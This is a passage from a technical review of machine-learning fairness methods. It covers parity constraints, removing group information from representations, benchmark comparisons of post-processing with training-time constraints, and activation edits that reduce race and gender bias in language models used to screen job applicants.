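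This is good evidence that a strong parity penalty can work by shifting scores according to inferred sex. The evidence is indirect because the researchers changed the group estimate in the imitation, not in the penalised network. Photographs also reveal sex far more reliably than most loan or job applications do, so a blind model would have more trouble reproducing group thresholds in lending or hiring.

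### Is it unequal treatment?

Openly setting a different threshold for each group may be more accurate, but it is often illegal. Since 1991, US employment law has prohibited different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even for affirmative action. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law leaves more room. They argue that inferring the group does not avoid the US ban, and that blind networks with a strong parity penalty are probably unlawful in many settings too. Lipton and colleagues are more cautious, and accept that blind constraints fit the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which left employers free to consider race while designing a test. Lohaus and colleagues call for a change in the law because, if they are right, US employers have no legally safe way to enforce strict parity on a model's decisions.

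Lenders face a similar risk from individual features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper from the US lender Upstart, proposes flagging any feature for which some range of values multiplies the odds of group membership by more than a chosen factor. With a factor of 19, the test flags a range if more than 95% of the people in it belong to a group that makes up half the population, or if more than 37% belong to a group that makes up 3%. It would flag hair length in the hiring simulation, where about 97% of applicants with hair longer than 20 cm are women. Lenders usually drop such features and lose some accuracy. Sharma instead adjusts them with a correction computed from the remaining features, but this also depends on inferring the group, because the correction works by using what those features together reveal about it.

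If an attribute is easy to read from a network, that is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it seems. Parikh and colleagues point out that the group may be readable simply because task-relevant features differ between groups. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) also warns that readable attributes need not influence predictions.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found support for both sides in chest X-ray models trained without a fairness constraint. Sex could be read almost perfectly from two of three sets of representations, yet men and women had nearly the same rate of underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model calls healthy. Age mattered more. After the researchers erased the demographic information that a linear model could read, the underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age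 group fell from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4 with one set of representations, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another. Changing the demographic information and checking whether decisions change is therefore a better test than checking whether the information can be read. This makes the 30% of decisions that changed the strongest part of Lohaus and colleagues' case, ahead of the 71 positive trends.

Ferrara proposes testing whether a second model can predict a person's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If it can, the first model is judged to be treating the groups differently. But this result doesn't prove unequal treatment. A lender may give income the same weight for everyone, and the group will still be predictable from the explanations if one group earns less.

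Lohaus and colleagues do not claim that every constraint method works by inferring the group, and they expected representation removal to behave differently because it is meant to hide the attribute in the last layer. But Divol and Gaucher's proof applies to any predictor that uses only the features and satisfies exact parity, including one built on a group-free representation. Complete removal would therefore still have to reorder people within groups, but earlier in the computation. The proof does not cover equalized odds or loose limits that allow part of the gap to remain.

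### Overcompensation for some people and too little for others

A model that infers group membership from other features can apply a correction to the wrong people, even when the total correction is the right size. Suppose a hiring test understates the ability of everyone in group B by 10 points, and the groups are otherwise alike and equal in size. The gap in average scores is entirely due to bias, so closing it does not overcompensate group B on average. An employer who is allowed to use group membership can make every score correct by adding 10 points to each score in group B.

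A blind employer needs another feature, such as one that 80% of group B and 20% of group A have. A bonus of $t$ points for this feature raises group B's average by $0.8t$ and group A's by $0.2t$, so closing the gap requires

$$0.8t-0.2t=10,\quad\text{or}\quad t\approx16.7$$

The four fifths of group B who have the feature get a 16.7-point bonus, which is 6.7 points too many. The rest of group B get nothing, although the test understated their ability by 10 points. The fifth of group A who have the feature also get 16.7 points, for no good reason. If 60% of group B and 40% of group A had the feature, the bonus would have to be 50 points to close the same 10-point gap. Weaker proxies therefore make the correction cruder, whereas they help to keep the group penalty out of the model when a developer only drops the attribute.

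Having to infer the group explains only part of the lost accuracy. Sex is easy to recognise in photographs, so models lose little accuracy when they are not given it, but parity still reduces accuracy. On the attractiveness task, requiring the parity gap to shrink by 80% instead of 50% lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with open thresholds and by 3.2 points with the two-headed network.

A constraint overcompensates a whole group when it closes more of the gap between groups than bias created. This can happen whether the employer uses the attribute openly or infers it from other features, so inference does not explain the overcompensation.

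## Experiments that remove group information from representations

Removing group information from a network's representations is meant to make the sensitive attribute harder to recover from them. Lohaus and colleagues found that a fairness constraint often made the attribute easier to recover from the network's last layer.

### How removal works

Most methods train an encoder, the part of a model that turns a person's features into a representation. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, write the objective as

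$$\min\ (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{task}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{group}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error in predicting the outcome and $L_{\text{group}}$ measures how much the representation reveals about the group. At $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary training, and a higher $\gamma$ puts more weight on hiding the group. The methods differ mainly in how they measure $L_{\text{group}}$.

Adversarial methods alternate between training two networks, an adversary and an encoder. They train the adversary to predict the group, then train the encoder to make those predictions worse while keeping the outcome predictable. If training works, the adversary ends up predicting the group no better than chance, but it can also fail because it is too small or has learned too slowly.

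Other methods directly penalise the difference between the two groups' distributions instead of training an opponent. The term $L_z$ in the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues applies this penalty to the groups' distributions over prototypes. A later method, Fair Normalizing Flows, estimates how each group's features are distributed, then trains a separate reversible map for each group until the mapped distributions match. If the estimates are right, the developer can calculate an upper limit on how well any classifier could guess the group from the mapped features. However, Cerrato and colleagues point out that this method needs the sensitive attribute for new cases as well as for training.

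Linear erasure works on an already trained model. LEACE, the best-known version, makes the average representation identical in both groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, explain that this is enough to stop a linear classifier from recovering the attribute. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover it. For example, suppose a representation is a single number that is 0 for everyone in group B and equally likely to be −1 or 1 for each member of group A. Both averages are 0, and a linear score ranks a random member of group A above a random member of group B exactly half the time. But a classifier that squares the number first identifies everyone's group correctly.

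To check whether group information remains, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from the representations. They then measure the probe's AUROC on people who were not in its training data. They use a new classifier because the encoder was trained against the original adversary, which may fail where a new classifier would succeed. Parikh and colleagues used five probes on their tabular data (logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks) and reported the highest AUROC. An AUROC of 0.5 means that these probes did no better than chance, but a different probe might still be able to predict the group.

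### Two kinds of removal and what each guarantees

Let $Z$ be the representation, and let the model approve whenever $Z$ falls in some region $R$. Full removal gives $Z$ the same distribution in both groups. Then

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(Z\in R\mid G=A)=P(Z\in R\mid G=B)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)$$

which is demographic parity, whatever the region. The minimum error under parity therefore applies when base rates differ.

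Within-class removal gives $Z$ the same distribution in both groups only among people with the same outcome. The same line of reasoning, with $Y=y$ added to every condition, yields

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0,1$$

which is equalized odds. That minimum error does not apply here, because selection rates can still differ.

Within-class removal deliberately leaves some group information in place. If $\pi_g$ is the base rate in group $g$, the distribution of representations in that group is

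$$p(z\mid g)=\pi_g\,p(z\mid Y=1)+(1-\pi_g)\,p(z\mid Y=0)$$

When base rates differ between groups, the outcome carries information about the group, so a probe can guess the group to the extent that it can guess the outcome. Predicting the group from the true outcome alone would give an AUROC of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|\pi_A-\pi_B|$, which is 0.65 for base rates of 60% and 30%. The group difference in outcomes does not account for any AUROC above that level.

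Removing group information within each class can still discard useful information. Suppose doctors tend to diagnose one sex later, so its recorded cases are more severe. Parikh and colleagues point out that within-class removal must then give severe cases in that sex the same representation as milder cases in the other. Within-class removal also generally conflicts with calibration by group.

### Tests on tabular data and chest X-rays

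Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds in 1,800 training runs on five tabular data sets and 60 runs on two diagnoses from chest X-rays. They varied the base rates of the tabular data by deleting positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. In the Dutch census, for example, the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation. Deleting half of the women who had one left training base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men.

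The table shows the results when half of the lower group's positives were deleted and Fair Normalizing Flows was used at its strongest setting to remove group information. The results are averages over three runs, and the equalized-odds gap is in percentage points.

| Task and sensitive attribute | AUROC: no removal | AUROC: full | AUROC: within-class | Gap: no removal | Gap: full | Gap: within-class |
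|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch occupation, sex | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Violent crime in US communities, racial make-up | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwanese credit default, sex | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Edema on X-rays, sex | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
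| Enlarged heart on X-rays, sex | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Full removal reduced the demographic parity gap to 5 points or less on every task, as expected from the proof. On the tabular data, it also lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and widened the equalized-odds gap in four of five cases. Accuracy on the Dutch data fell from 82% to 64%. The ordinary model overestimated Dutch women's chances of a high-level occupation by 12 points on average. After full removal, the model overestimated women's chances by 22 points and underestimated men's by the same amount.

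The surplus helps explain why removal hurt the Dutch predictions so much and the X-ray predictions so little. A probe of the ordinary Dutch model reached an AUROC of 0.77 for sex, and the outcome alone could account for 0.71, given base rates of 20% and 62%. Most of the information the probe detected was therefore about occupation, and full removal had to destroy it. On the edema X-rays the probe reached 0.98, while the difference in base rates accounts for only about 0.55. Nearly all the information about sex was therefore irrelevant to the diagnosis and could be removed without much harm. But removal was also less complete on the X-rays, where probes still reached 0.62 and 0.64, compared with 0.52 on the Dutch data.

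In another test on the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues used a constraint that aligned only the final score across the groups and left the representation unchanged. Both this constraint and full removal brought the parity gap below 1 point, but AUROC was 0.81 with the constraint and 0.71 with removal. Removal therefore reduced AUROC by more than twice as much. This is a single data set, but the result agrees with the earlier proof that complete removal can't be more accurate than the best model under a parity constraint.

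The within-class figures need more caution, because the individual runs that Parikh and colleagues list for the same condition show worse results than their averages. On Adult, the equalized-odds gap is between 41 and 48 points in the individual runs, not 8. On the Dutch data, AUROC is 0.86 or 0.87 and the gap is 6 or 7 points, which is slightly larger than with no removal. The full-removal averages match the individual runs, so the damage from full removal is well supported. The claim that within-class removal achieves equalized odds with almost no loss in predictive performance is less secure. The crime data have a separate problem, because very few test cases fall into one of the groups that the gap compares.

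On the X-rays, moderate removal equalized error rates better than strong removal. With $\gamma=0.5$, full removal cut the equalized-odds gap for edema from 10 points to 2, but with $\gamma=0.95$ the gap was 5 points. The earlier formula for the gap in selection rates may explain why. Edema was 10 points more common in men in the test data, and a model with an AUROC of 0.84 typically has a true positive rate about 50 points above its false positive rate. Such a model would flag men about 5 points more often than women if its error rates were equal across the sexes. The ordinary model flagged men 15 points more often. Moderate removal reduced this difference to 7 points, close to the 5 expected under equalized odds, while strong removal reduced it to 1, which was too low.

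### When base rates change after training

Suppose a hospital keeps using the same model while a disease becomes more common among women, but ill and healthy patients of each sex otherwise look as they did before. The encoder is unchanged, so the representations of ill and healthy patients of each sex keep the same distributions. If within-class removal was exact before the change, it remains exact, and the model still satisfies equalized odds. Full removal is not guaranteed to remain exact, because it matched the two mixtures in the formula above, and the base rate that weights the women's mixture has changed.

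In a lending example, a lender approves 45% of each group after group information is fully removed. In group A, where 60% would repay, it approves 70% of repayers and 7.5% of defaulters. In group B, where 30% would repay, it approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. If group B's repayment rate then rises to 50% and these approval rates stay the same, the lender approves 55% of group B but still 45% of group A.

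Parikh and colleagues tested this by training on data with equal base rates and then widening the difference in the test data. With full removal, the parity gap grew from 2 points to 19. With within-class removal, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, moving from 5 points to 3, while the parity gap grew from 1 point to 32. Full removal was still the better choice for parity, though it no longer kept the gap small. Calibration differences between the groups also grew, including for the ordinary model.

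The proof covers only changes in base rates. If a hospital buys a different scanner, or women start to seek treatment earlier, the data for ill patients change, and even exact within-class removal can fail. The X-ray experiments do not test such changes, because Parikh and colleagues altered the base rates in the same way for training and testing.

### What removal leaves behind

Cerrato and colleagues ran the most thorough search for group information left in representations. They applied eight removal methods to six data sets, then tried to predict the sensitive attribute from the resulting representations using automated machine learning, which tries many kinds of classifier and keeps the best. This took 110,000 fits. Four methods came close to hiding the attribute at high values of $\gamma$, and all four either added random noise or reduced the representation to coarse values. With the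 other four, including adversarial training and the 2013 method, classifiers could still predict the attribute well above chance at many or all settings. Half the methods therefore failed in this experiment, whereas Parikh and colleagues write that most well-known methods fail at removal.

Cerrato and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why group information is hard to remove. If every layer of a network is a one-to-one function, two different people never get the same representation, so in exact arithmetic no information is lost and the group remains recoverable in principle. This doesn't show that removal is impossible, because some popular layers are not one-to-one, computers round their numbers, and a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can give different people the same representation. Information that exists in principle may also be too scrambled for any practical classifier to find.

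A model's decisions can look fair even when its representations still reveal the sensitive attribute. On COMPAS, adversarial training left race readable in the representations, but decisions based on them differed little between racial groups. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier may be responsible. When group and outcome are correlated, a classifier that predicts the outcome badly also separates the groups less. A researcher who checks only the decisions could mistake poor prediction for successful removal of group information.

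Parikh and colleagues had the same difficulty in a smaller trial, which tested 51 settings on the edema task. The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.84 for edema, and a probe for sex had an AUROC of 0.96.

| Method | AUROC for edema | Best probe for sex |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| LEACE | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues | 0.83–0.84 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Matching distributions with a penalty (MMD) | 0.80–0.82 | 0.51–0.65 |
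| Obliviator, a nonlinear erasure method | 0.75–0.76 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Same output for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Methods that hid sex more thoroughly tended to predict edema less well. LEACE's failure is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only linear probes. Each result comes from a single training run, and Parikh and colleagues warn against treating the results as general judgments of the methods.

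### Why removal cannot help on familiar data

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that, under ideal conditions, discarding information cannot make predictions more accurate when the test data come from the same population as the training data. Outside those conditions, it might improve accuracy if the information was misleading.

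They divide a case's features into those that the disease causes and those that group membership causes. For a photograph of a skin lesion, these could be the lesion and the surrounding skin colour. If skin colour adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion is known, a well-trained ordinary model already ignores it, so removing it changes nothing. If skin colour does help to predict the recorded diagnosis, perhaps because doctors labelled some patients differently, removing it makes predictions worse on any test data with the same pattern. Removal can therefore improve accuracy only if the pattern disappears when the model goes into use.

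The proof assumes that the ordinary model has learned everything it can from the data. It also assumes that the two sets of features are separable, which they often are not.

Jones and colleagues then trained 660 models on X-rays, photographs of skin and images of the eye, covering eleven combinations of data set and sensitive attribute. When training and test data matched, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven combinations. They also corrupted one group's training data by blurring half of its images of ill patients, deleting half of its ill patients, or relabelling half of them as healthy, and then tested the models on uncorrupted data.

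Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group when the images were blurred and the group was easy to recognise from an image. It helped little when images had been deleted or relabelled. When the group was hard to recognise, removal substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, possibly because the same features indicated both the group and the disease. The relabelling result does not contradict Blum and Stangl's proof that a fairness constraint can undo mislabelling, because that proof requires equal true base rates, which these data sets do not guarantee, and concerns constraints that differ from full removal.

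### Reusing a representation for new tasks

Poor accuracy might be acceptable if the representation could safely be given to anyone. Zemel and colleagues had this use in mind, and Cerrato and colleagues consider it the only advantage that removal has over simpler methods. But researchers usually test a representation on the same task they used to train it.

In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) show why testing a representation on a single task proves little. On a single task, removing group information is a roundabout way to train one fair model. A developer could replace the whole representation with that model's yes-or-no prediction and keep the same accuracy and fairness on the task, but the result would be useless for any other task.

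Their benchmark, TransFair, therefore adds four new tasks to each of two data sets. One covers 183,896 working Californians, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The other has 218,415 health records, and the sensitive attribute is whether the person is over 60. The researchers trained five removal methods on one task per data set, such as predicting income above $50,000, and then used the resulting representations in ordinary classifiers for the new tasks.

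All five methods did reasonably well when the new task resembled the old one and much worse when it didn't. On the health data, some supposedly fair representations even led to larger parity gaps than the raw data did. Complete removal of information about age would have made that impossible, so the representations must still have contained some. That information wasn't useful for the training task but was useful for a new one.

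The new tasks were not unusually hard, since one of the methods found a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness when Pouget and colleagues trained it directly on each of them. They also changed three of the methods so that the representation had to preserve the original features, not just the answer to one task. This clearly improved one method's results on unrelated tasks but worsened them on similar ones. The gains for the other two were small. The benchmark measures only demographic parity, so it doesn't test whether removing group information within each class would transfer any better.

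### Editing race and gender in language models

Karvonen and Marks report one of the best results for removing group information, in a study of language models that screen job applicants. They gave each model pairs of real IT résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Instructions not to discriminate kept the gaps in interview rates small when prompts were short and simple. When the researchers added a description of the company, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, the gaps grew to as much as 12 points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found the same preferences and a penalty for disabled candidates.

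Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal activations of four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. For each attribute, they averaged the activations for two groups of made-up applicants and took the difference, scaled by how much each activation varies. This gave a direction $u$ of length one. They set $b$ to the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, and replaced every activation $v$ with

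$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

For every candidate, the edit moves the activation to the midpoint along this direction and leaves its perpendicular components unchanged. The edit applies in every layer and at every word of the prompt.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. One test used résumés that gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The unedited models favoured candidates with links to the historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of that preference, although the researchers had built it from made-up applicants with explicit signs of race and had not designed it for indirect signs like these.

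The edit lowered scores only slightly on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Two models lost less than half a point, one lost 1.1 points and the smallest lost 3.7. The experiment did not measure who would have done the job well, so it does not show how the edit affected hiring accuracy. The edit also seems to have changed more than bias. In the realistic setting, the smallest model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. Closing a 12-point gap by raising only the less favoured of two equally sized groups would lift the average by 6 points. The rise is therefore too large to be mainly the correction of bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes.

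The design also suits removal unusually well. Each pair of résumés describes the same qualifications, so group membership should make no difference, and there is no difference in base rates for the edit to remove. The argument of Jones and colleagues allows removal to help here, because the task gives no reason to keep the model's existing preference. With real applicants whose qualifications differ by group, full removal would again have to reduce accuracy. The edit is less than full removal, because it fixes a single direction per attribute and does not try to hide race or gender from every probe.

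Stronger edits have not reliably done better. Setting the component along the direction to zero, instead of to the midpoint, damaged the two Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a related problem with switching the gender in a representation while leaving the profession classifier unchanged. With one language model, BERT, accuracy fell from 78% when only the groups' averages were matched to 74% when the covariances were matched too, and the gender gap in true positive rates widened. The experiment tested switching gender rather than erasing it, but it shows that matching more of a distribution can do more harm.

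Editing a representation also does not always have the intended effect on the output. In recommendation systems built on language models, *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) found that erasing a demographic direction reduced the models' internal sensitivity to it without a matching reduction in the differences between recommendations. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, takes a more selective approach, identifying the concepts in a text model that most reveal gender and deleting only those.

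### Does partial removal help as regularisation?

The favourable results mostly come from incomplete removal. Parikh and colleagues propose that earlier studies reported benefits because their methods left some group information in place, and that reducing this information acts as regularisation, meaning a restriction that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Jones and colleagues allow that this could happen when data are scarce or a model is not fully trained, but doubt that it matters much for large models trained on large data sets.

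The X-ray experiment provides the clearest support. After adversarial training, a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.95, so the training had removed very little of that information. Yet the equalized-odds gap for edema was about 3 points, compared with 10 for the ordinary model in the main experiment, and AUROC for edema stayed at 0.84. The two experiments may not have used the same base rates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Askari and Golnari's earlier result also supports this, since erasing only the linearly readable information reduced the underdiagnosis gap between age groups.

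If regularisation were the main reason, though, predictions on new patients should also become more accurate, and they rarely do. Removal never clearly raised accuracy in the eleven combinations that Jones and colleagues tested on familiar data, and the X-ray models in the main experiment of Parikh and colleagues lost a little AUROC at every strength. The gaps can also shrink for the same reason that moderate removal worked on edema. Equalized odds requires a gap in selection rates that is smaller than the ordinary model's but larger than zero, so a partial correction can bring the model close to equalized odds without improving what it has learned.

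A control in the trial of 51 settings helps to separate the two ideas. Parikh and colleagues passed the ordinary model's representation through a narrower layer and trained that layer only to predict edema, with no penalty for revealing sex. The best probe's score for sex fell from 0.96 to between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on the setting, while AUROC for edema fell only from 0.840 to 0.833. Compression alone therefore discarded much of the surplus information, as the regularisation account predicts, but it did not make the diagnosis more accurate.

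## Benchmarks that compare many methods on the same data

The experiments on unawareness, constraints and removal used different data sets, models and settings, so a developer cannot rank the approaches by comparing their results. Benchmarks avoid this problem by running many methods on the same data, but two large benchmarks still led to opposite conclusions about post-processing, probably because their comparisons were set up differently.

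### What a fair comparison needs

In the loan pool, the groups' true and false positive rates both differed by 30 points, and exact equalized odds lowered accuracy from 78% to 70%. If the lender accepts a smaller correction, and makes some decisions at random where necessary, the best it can do with the same scores is:

| Largest permitted gap in either rate | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 points (no constraint) | 78.0% |
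| 20 points | 76.5% |
| 10 points | 74.5% |
| 0 points | 70.0% |

These four options lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot improve in accuracy or fairness without getting worse in the other. If a new training method is 75% accurate and leaves a gap of 20 points, it lies below the frontier, because post-processing the old model's decisions would give 76.5% accuracy with the same gap. But a researcher who compared the new method only with post-processing for exact equalized odds would report a 5-point gain in accuracy. A fair comparison therefore uses the same permitted gap for both methods.

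A sound comparison also needs to use the same base model for every method. On the census income task, Höltgen and Oliver gained 5 points of accuracy by switching from logistic regression to boosted trees, so a fairness method built on trees could easily beat one built on logistic regression without handling fairness any better. Unequal tuning can distort results in the same way, as it did in the FETA experiment, where the unaware network was barely trained. Researchers also need to repeat the test on several random splits of the data, or estimate the uncertainty another way, because on a data set as small as German credit, accuracy can vary more between test samples than between many methods.

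The definition of the groups can change how methods rank, since some methods handle only two groups and others handle combinations of race, sex and age. The benchmark by Defrance and colleagues lets researchers vary this definition while keeping the rest of the training procedure the same.

### Unprocessing

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) is the main test of training-time constraints. Hundreds of papers had reported improvements over the post-processing method that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. Cruz and Hardt suspected that many of these papers had compared methods that used different base models or allowed different gaps between groups.

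To solve the first problem, they take a model trained under a constraint, keep its scores, and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, however large the gap. They call this unprocessing because it roughly reverses post-processing. Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 25 points, and a constrained one is 77% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. If the constrained model reaches only 79% after unprocessing, its scores are slightly worse than the ordinary model's, and thresholds on the ordinary model should do at least as well at a gap of 5 points. If it reaches 81%, the constrained training found better scores, and the developer should apply thresholds to those scores instead.

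Group thresholds are optimal when the scores are accurate enough, but mathematicians have constructed cases in which another model is better to post-process than the one with the best unconstrained accuracy. Cruz and Hardt wanted to know whether such cases occur in real data.

The researchers used five prediction tasks from the US census, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each, and a medical survey of 49,075 people. Race was the sensitive attribute, with four groups in the census data and three in the survey. They combined four ordinary types of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Two of these methods alter the data before training: the 2013 representation method of Zemel and colleagues, and a method that removes correlation with the sensitive attribute. The other three enforce a constraint during training: two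 versions of the reductions approach, and FairGBM, a constrained form of boosted trees. They trained each of the resulting 20 combinations 50 times with randomly chosen settings. They then repeated the census experiments with only Black and white people, for a total of 11,000 models in 11 scenarios.

For each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one that was most accurate on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then calculated the best group thresholds for that model at each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and tested everything on held-out data.

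The most accurate model, with thresholds applied, matched or beat all the other models in every scenario and at every permitted gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The intervals were narrow for the census tasks but wide for the medical survey, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for another method there.

### What the result implies for constraints

When Cruz and Hardt unprocessed the constrained models on the income task, accuracy and gaps both rose until the models overlapped with the ordinary ones. The constraint had therefore barely harmed what the models learned about people's incomes. It had mainly changed the cutoff between positive and negative decisions, which a developer could have done after training by adjusting thresholds. This suggests that most of the accuracy lost under a well-tuned constraint is due to the fairness metric, and that enforcing the metric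 during training neither avoids that loss nor adds much to it.

Training-time constraints, however, were hard to aim at a particular target because the gap they left varied widely from one model to the next. The two versions of the reductions approach also took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while using thresholds added little time.

The same experiment allows a comparison of constraints with removal. Without threshold adjustment, one version of the reductions approach and FairGBM had the best balance of accuracy and fairness among the fairness methods. The two methods that alter the data did worse, and the 2013 representation method achieved small gaps between groups only with a large loss of accuracy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if constraints reduced accuracy more than removal did. But the benchmark measured equalized odds, while the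 2013 method aims at demographic parity, so some of its poor performance comes from the choice of metric.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate base model was produced with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt take this to mean that in these cases the method improved fairness by producing better scores. Chance and extra computing time could also explain the result. Boosted trees produced the best model on every task, and 250 of the 300 boosted-tree models in each scenario used a fairness method, so one of those would often be the most accurate even if fairness training made no difference to the scores. Cruz and Hardt also point out that some fairness methods had far more computing time than ordinary training.

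The result covers equalized odds on tabular data, where boosted trees probably come close to the best possible scores. It does not cover demographic parity, images or text. The benchmark measures accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. The training and test data for each census task came from the same survey year, so the result does not show how well the thresholds would work in a new population. Most importantly, a US employer barred from setting different cutoffs by race cannot use the winning method, and the benchmark does not settle whether a blind constraint or plain unawareness is better for such an employer.

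The experiments with two groups also cast doubt on some older benchmarks. With only Black and white people in the data, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two of them. A fairness method had almost nothing to correct on those two tasks, so any method would have appeared to lose little accuracy.

### Why earlier comparisons gave other answers

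An early attempt to put a number on the trade-off came from Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*. They penalised models for giving different predictions to people from different groups who had similar outcomes, and defined the price of fairness as

$$\text{PoF}(\alpha)=\frac{\text{lowest error with at most a share } \alpha \text{ of the original unfairness}}{\text{error of the unconstrained model}}$$

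A price of 1.2 at $\alpha=0.5$ means that halving the unfairness raises squared error by 20%. Dividing by the unconstrained error makes data sets with different scales comparable. Among the six data sets, the price rose only mildly for COMPAS and a set of prison sentences as the fairness constraint tightened, but steadily for law students and for crime rates in US communities. Berk and colleagues concluded that the trade-off depends heavily on the data and found no universal rule.

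However, the price of fairness can also be low because the model predicts badly and has little accuracy to lose. Predicting the same value for everybody satisfies the fairness measure perfectly, so the price can never exceed the error of the best constant prediction divided by the error of the model. If the model's squared error is only 10% lower than the constant's, the price cannot go above $1/0.9$, or 1.11. If it is 60% lower, the price can reach 2.5.

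In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) ran 18 variants of 13 fairness methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets. They found that post-processing was on average 2 to 5% less accurate than other methods with the same fairness target, which contradicts Cruz and Hardt's findings.

Two features of the set-up probably explain the conflict. First, the 2022 study's version of equalized-odds post-processing uses a model's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores. To approve more people in one group, it has to reverse refusals at random, so an applicant with a 5% chance of repaying is as likely to benefit as one with a 49% chance. Thresholds on the scores would approve the applicant with the 49% chance first. Second, the method aims for equal rates, while several of the training-time methods let the developer leave part of the gap in place. Cruz and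 Hardt warn about this mismatch. The 2022 result is therefore fair evidence against a crude form of post-processing, but only weak evidence against using thresholds.

Other findings from the same benchmark agree with the theory. On Adult, the ordinary model came close to equal error rates but was far from demographic parity, and methods that enforced parity generally lost more accuracy than those that targeted error rates. Many methods also overcorrected, leaving a generally small gap in favour of the group they were meant to help.

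Tuning can eliminate the trade-off, at least for modest improvements in fairness. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings on each of four data sets and kept the most accurate. They then trained 960 networks with each of two fairness methods and chose the fairest one whose validation accuracy was at least as high as the ordinary network's. With adversarial training applied to the predictions, the results on test data were:

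| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68.8% | 69.4% | 14.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Adult, sex | 85.4% | 85.6% | 18.4 points | 14.9 points |
| Bank marketing, type of job | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Patient health records, age | 86.0% | 86.4% | 39.7 points | 38.9 points |

Accuracy never fell. Most of the racial gap disappeared on COMPAS, but almost all of the age gap remained on the health records. Ordinary networks also overfitted most on COMPAS, so the fairness penalty may have helped there by acting as regularisation.

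The fair networks had an advantage because the researchers could choose from ten times as many of them. When the researchers kept the ordinary network's settings and tuned only the weight on fairness, no fair network on Adult or the bank data was fairer while matching the ordinary network's validation accuracy. Some of the fairness gained without losing accuracy therefore came from a wider search over settings unrelated to fairness. Such a search is still useful to a developer who has the computing resources for it, and the result is consistent with the evidence on model multiplicity.

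*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested nine fairness methods and 50 combinations of them on four data sets. A combination might, for instance, alter the data, train the model under a constraint and then adjust its decisions. Combinations were generally fairer but less accurate than single methods, though adding another method did not always make a model fairer or less accurate.

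### When records of the sensitive attribute are wrong or missing

All of these benchmarks assume that researchers know everyone's group. In practice, a lender may have to guess it from names and addresses. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 classifiers while deliberately adding errors to the records of people's sex. Two classifiers had no fairness component, seven were standard fairness methods, and three were designed for unreliable group records. The other two never see the sensitive attribute. They give more weight in training to cases that the model gets wrong, because these may include a disadvantaged group.

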